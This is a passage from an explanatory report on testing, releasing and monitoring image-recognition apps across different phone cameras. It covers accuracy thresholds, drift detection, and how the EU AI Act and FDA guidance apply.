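Suppose the plant team had chosen a minimum accuracy of 75 per cent and a maximum gap of 10 points. Older cheap Androids fail the minimum. Recent cheap Androids pass it if each of the three tested phones scored about 81 per cent on 1,000 objects, but they fail the gap rule because they are 11 points behind recent iPhones. The minimum should come first because a gap rule alone would pass a model that was 60 per cent accurate on every phone, and a team could satisfy the gap rule by making the model worse on iPhones.

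The lowest of 12 scores is low partly by chance. If the model's true accuracy were 85 per cent on all 12 phones, and the team tested each on a different set of 200 objects, the lowest score would average about 81 per cent. A team can therefore retest a failing phone on new objects, but it should set the number of retests in advance, because a phone that should fail will eventually pass if the team keeps retesting it.

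The minimum also has to cover every kind of error that matters. With Marsden and colleagues' skin-cancer software, all three phones would have passed a 90 per cent minimum for detecting cancer, but both iPhones would have failed a 50 per cent minimum for clearing harmless lesions.

### Phones that nobody tested

Most phone models will have no test result. The simplest rule is to give an untested phone the result of its group, but the rule's reliability depends on how well the team grouped the phones and how many it tested. If the team tests three phones drawn at random from a group and all three pass, up to 63 per cent of the phones in that group could still fail, by the same formula as for the whole installed base.

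For the plant app, that risk may be acceptable. The team could release to untested phones in the groups that passed, and check a small sample of real photographs from each phone model as its owners start using the app. A medical team would have more reason to refuse a phone until someone has tested it.

A new phone shouldn't automatically inherit its predecessor's result, since even two generations of iPhone often led to different labels in the skin-cancer study. The rule can also be unfair to an older, cheap Android with an unusually good camera, which would fail with the rest of its group. The team could let owners of a blocked model request a test, and test the most requested models first.

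### Four ways to release

| Release | Who loses out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All phones | Owners of weak phones, through wrong answers | They may not know that their phone is the reason |
| List of supported phones | Owners of old, cheap, rare or very new phones | The list goes out of date |
| Phone supplied with the product | Anyone who can't get or afford the kit | The maker stops selling or updates the phone |
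| Image-quality check | Owners of phones whose pictures keep failing | Clear pictures can still mislead the model |

*Releasing to all phones* formally excludes nobody. That can be reasonable for an app that identifies garden plants, especially if it warns owners of weak phones and shows them several possible names. It would be indefensible for a cervical screening model like Ahmed and colleagues', which failed on the Galaxy J8 before retraining.

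*A list of supported phones* limits the product to cameras that someone has tested. Google publishes one for ARCore, its augmented reality software, and checks each phone's camera and motion sensors before certifying it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similarly specified cameras for some medical products. Its 2018 authorisation of IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, specified one retinal camera, the Topcon NW400, and its 2020 clearance of a competitor, EyeArt, named two Canon cameras. Such a list is more practical for clinics, which can buy a listed camera, than for consumers, few of whom will buy a phone to use an app.

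In the plant example, leaving out both cheap Android groups would exclude 8 per cent of the expected photographs in country A and 35 per cent in country B. Reported accuracy would rise from 87.4 to 89.6 per cent because it would cover only the remaining users, none of whom would get better answers than before. A team that publishes the higher figure should publish the excluded share beside it, by country, and also by income if it has studied who owns which phone.

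*Supplying a phone* means the team doesn't have to choose which of thousands of models to support. It can fix the app, the capture settings and any attachment, and test the exact combination that users will have. This suits a clinic that photographs many patients with one handset. It excludes clinics that can't afford the phone and people at home who would have used their own. People with old phones are no worse off than anyone else if they receive the kit. But the maker will stop selling the phone after a few years, and its replacement will need a new cross-device test.

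*An image-quality check* judges each picture instead of the phone. The app can ask for another photo if the first is dark or blurred, and refer the case to a person if the retakes fail too. An expensive phone can produce a bad picture and a cheap one a good picture, so this seems fairer than a list. But the refusals may still fall mostly on owners of cheap phones. If the app refuses a share $r$ of pictures and is right on a share $a$ of those it accepts, the share of all pictures that get a right answer is

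$$S = (1-r)\,a$$

Suppose the app refuses 5 per cent of pictures from a recent iPhone and is right on 92 per cent of the rest, so $S$ is 87.4 per cent. On an older, cheap Android phone, it refuses 40 per cent and is right on 90 per cent of the rest, so $S$ is 54 per cent. The two phones differ by only two percentage points in accuracy on accepted pictures, but by 33 points in the chance of getting a right answer.

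Retaking a refused photo helps if the cause was a shaky hand. If each attempt had an independent 40 per cent chance of refusal, only 6.4 per cent of users would be refused three times in a row. If the cause is a poor lens, the second and third photos will probably fail like the first. Owners of that phone are then routinely referred to a person, so somebody has to pay for enough staff. A person who receives only the photo also can't see detail that the phone has removed, and may need to examine the patient or the plant directly.

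A check for darkness and blur will miss some problems that matter, such as a strong colour cast in a sharp, well-exposed picture. On Tang's retinal pictures, a check that matched the specialists' judgements of quality would have rejected Nikon images about twice as often as Canon ones, and it wouldn't have shown whether the model worked on the accepted images.

### Monitoring by phone and software version

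After release, the team can see how the app performs on phones it never bought. For each picture, the app should record the phone's model code, system version, lens and capture mode, along with the app and model versions. The system version matters because owners don't all update at once. If an update lowers accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent and a quarter of a phone's owners have installed it, the average for that phone falls only to 85 per cent.

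The team can spot some problems without knowing the correct answers. It can track how often users on each phone model retake a picture, have one refused by the app, or give up. If refusals on one model rise from 6 to 15 per cent in the week after an update, its pictures have probably changed. A fall in refusals can also be a bad sign, because new sharpening software could make blurred pictures pass the blur check without restoring any detail.

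Accuracy is harder to follow because someone has to find out the right answer for each picture. Suppose the app is 90 per cent accurate on every phone, and then 2 per cent of users switch to a new model on which it is only 70 per cent accurate. If everyone uses the app equally often, overall accuracy becomes

$$0.98 \times 90 + 0.02 \times 70 = 89.6 \text{ per cent}$$

A 20-point loss on one phone has lowered the overall figure by 0.4 points. If a million users each take ten photographs a year, that means 40,000 more wrong answers a year, all for owners of that phone.

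Nobody would notice a fall of 0.4 points in an ordinary check. With 1,000 labelled pictures drawn from all users, the standard error is about 0.9 points, and only about 20 of the pictures would come from the new phone. The team would need roughly 45,000 labelled pictures to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall in the overall figure.

The team needs to label far fewer pictures if it samples the new phone separately. Suppose it labels 50 pictures from that phone and investigates whenever the model gets ten or more wrong. If accuracy on the phone were still 90 per cent, the team would investigate about 2 per cent of the time. If accuracy had fallen to 70 per cent, it would investigate about 96 per cent of the time. The 50 pictures should come from many owners.

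Applying the same rule to 200 phone models every month would produce about five false alarms a month even if nothing had changed. The team can label another 50 pictures from a flagged phone before it acts. When calculating overall accuracy, it also has to weight the results by each phone's share of use, because it deliberately oversampled rare phones.

### Testing again after a camera update

Repeating the paired test on a software update can reveal a change in results before most owners install the update. The team keeps its test phones and a set of printed targets, and photographs the targets under the same lamp before and after updating. It must take the first photos before the update is installed, because a phone may not allow a return to the old software. If the team can afford two handsets of the same model, it should update only one. If the results change on both, the cause is more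 likely the lamp or the prints than the update.

Printed leaves suit a comparison over months because they don't wilt. The team still needs some real leaves, because a phone maker could change portrait or night processing in ways that wouldn't show up in photos of a flat, well-lit print.

### Detecting changed pictures without labels

Nobody can label every picture, so teams also look for changes in the pictures themselves. One method is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. The team chooses a measurement, such as sharpness, and compares its distribution on the new phone with its distribution on the tested phones. If $F_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(x)$ are the shares of pictures with a value of $x$ or less, the test statistic is the largest difference between them:

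$$D = \max_x \bigl|F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{old}}(x)\bigr|$$

With $n$ old and $m$ new pictures, a value of $D$ above about $1.36\sqrt{1/n + 1/m}$ is significant at the 5 per cent level. For 1,000 old and 400 new pictures, this limit is 0.08. If 30 per cent of the old pictures and 55 per cent of the new ones have a sharpness below 0.4, $D$ is at least 0.25, which is above the limit and triggers an alarm.

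The alarm can go off because the pictures differ, even if the model does just as well on them. For example, the new phone's owners may photograph more hedges. With 100,000 pictures on each side, the limit falls to 0.006, so even small, harmless differences will often set off the alarm. The team could require a minimum size of $D$ as well as statistical significance.

Missed failures are more dangerous. Suppose the app looks for small rust spots on leaves, and a new phone's noise reduction removes the spots while leaving brightness, colour and overall sharpness nearly unchanged. The model labels the diseased leaves healthy with high confidence. $D$ stays close to zero for every measurement, so the test raises no alarm. Running the test on the model's confidence would also miss the failure if that confidence is as high as before.

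### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Another method, *average thresholded confidence*, estimates accuracy directly. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer for picture $x$. On $n$ labelled pictures from tested phones, the team finds the threshold $t$ at which the share of pictures above it equals the model's accuracy. It then counts the share above the same threshold among $m$ unlabelled pictures from the new phone:

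$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s(x_i)\ge t] = A_{\text{tested}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[s(x'_j)\ge t]$$

If the model is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled pictures, and 900 of the 1,000 have a confidence of at least 0.62, then $t$ = 0.62. The table shows two possible results for 500 pictures from a new phone, where the model's true accuracy is 70 per cent.

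| Model's behaviour on the new phone | Pictures at or above 0.62 | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes less sure | 350 | 70% | 70% |
| Stays sure and is often wrong | 450 | 90% | 70% |

The estimate is good in the first case because confidence falls as much as accuracy does. In the second it is 20 points too high. More unlabelled pictures wouldn't help, since a phone on which the model was 90 per cent accurate could produce the same scores.

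How often phones cause the second kind of failure is unknown, but Cidon and colleagues' results on unstable pictures are a bad sign for any method based on confidence. A low estimate is still a good reason to label pictures from that phone first, though a high one doesn't justify skipping it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets rules on data (Article 10) and on accuracy and robustness (Article 15), but only for *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that is covered by the safety laws in Annex I and needs assessment by an outside body. A skin-cancer app that needs such an assessment as a medical device would be high-risk, but the garden plant app would not. Annex III covers remote biometric identification but excludes systems that only confirm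 a person's claimed identity, so many phone identity checks probably fall outside that entry.

Neither article mentions phones or sets a minimum accuracy. The right-hand column below is interpretation.

| What the Act requires | What probably follows for phones |
|---|---|
| Data relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose (Article 10) | Training and test pictures should reflect the phones that users own |
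| Data that takes account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the purpose requires (Article 10) | A team should check the mix of phones in each country |
| Identifying relevant data gaps and how to address them (Article 10) | An audit should list missing phones and combinations |
| Appropriate accuracy and robustness, consistent throughout the system's life (Article 15) | A team should test again after camera updates |
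| Accuracy levels and measures in the instructions for use (Article 15) | Results by phone group would be useful there, though the article doesn't ask for them |
| As much resilience as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings (Article 15) | The model should tolerate ordinary differences in camera processing |

A company could argue that its product is only for ten named phones, so its data only needs to represent those ten. This argument has some merit, because the Act ties representativeness to the intended purpose, which the provider defines. It would be weaker if the company let users install the app on any phone and mentioned the ten in small print.

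The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. A system already on the market by the date that applies to it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether retraining a model for new phones counts as a significant design change is open to interpretation.

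The requirements for medical apps could still be reduced. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where existing product laws protect people at least as well as the Act, and it may then limit some of the Act's duties, including those in Articles 10 and 15. The amendment removed machinery from the part of Annex I where those duties apply directly, but it kept medical devices there.

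A new Article 4a also lets developers process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions, including that no other data would be enough. This could matter to a team that wants to test combinations of phone and ethnic group. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

### What the FDA recommends

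In the United States, the FDA regulates medical software. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers capture equipment much more directly than the EU Act does, but it is a draft marked "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October that the agency had made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months. Even the final version would contain recommendations, not binding rules. In the draft, "device" means the medical product, such as a skin-cancer app, not the phone.

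The FDA recommends that a company's application include a list of compatible input devices and instructions for capturing the data, where applicable. For labelling, it recommends a list or specification of compatible equipment when the software needs input from "other medical devices", and gives an X-ray machine as an example. This may not cover an ordinary phone, which usually isn't a medical device. But the FDA also recommends that the labelling explain performance across important subgroups, including data collection equipment.

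The draft comes closest to a rule on phones in its plan for analysing test results, which lists "data acquisition equipment (e.g., camera brand)" among the subgroups that a company should generally compare. Brand predicted little in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so a team would do better to report results by phone model or group as well. If the company claims a particular level of performance for a subgroup, the FDA expects a test large enough to support the claim. Otherwise it asks only for a reasonable number of patients in each subgroup.

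The FDA also warns that good results in some subgroups can hide bad ones in others, and that poor performance in a subgroup may limit the uses the product is suitable for. For a phone app, this could mean a shorter list of supported phones. The agency sets no minimum accuracy or maximum gap between subgroups, but recommends that companies set their criteria for success before the study and justify them clinically.

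The draft describes a misleading dataset in which the same instrument took every picture of diseased patients. An audit that compares phones with labels looks for this fault. The FDA also recommends that test data generally come from different clinical sites than the training data, and suggests that three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. If the software rejects poor pictures, the company should describe the criteria and how they fit the intended patients and places of use.

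On monitoring, the draft states that changes in the systems that produce a model's inputs may affect its performance without users noticing. A phone's camera update is such a change, though the draft doesn't mention phones. Whether the company must submit a monitoring plan depends on the route to market. The FDA generally doesn't require one for a 510(k), the route for products similar to ones already on sale. It may require one for a new type of product, and may make one a condition of approval for the highest-risk products. Separate regulations already require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

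A company that wants to add phones after release may be able to agree the procedure with the FDA in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on plans that describe future changes to AI software. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the company can make the changes in it without a new application each time. The guidance appears to allow a plan that sets out the paired test and the minimum accuracy each new phone must meet before it joins the supported list. The FDA would still have to accept that procedure for the specific product.
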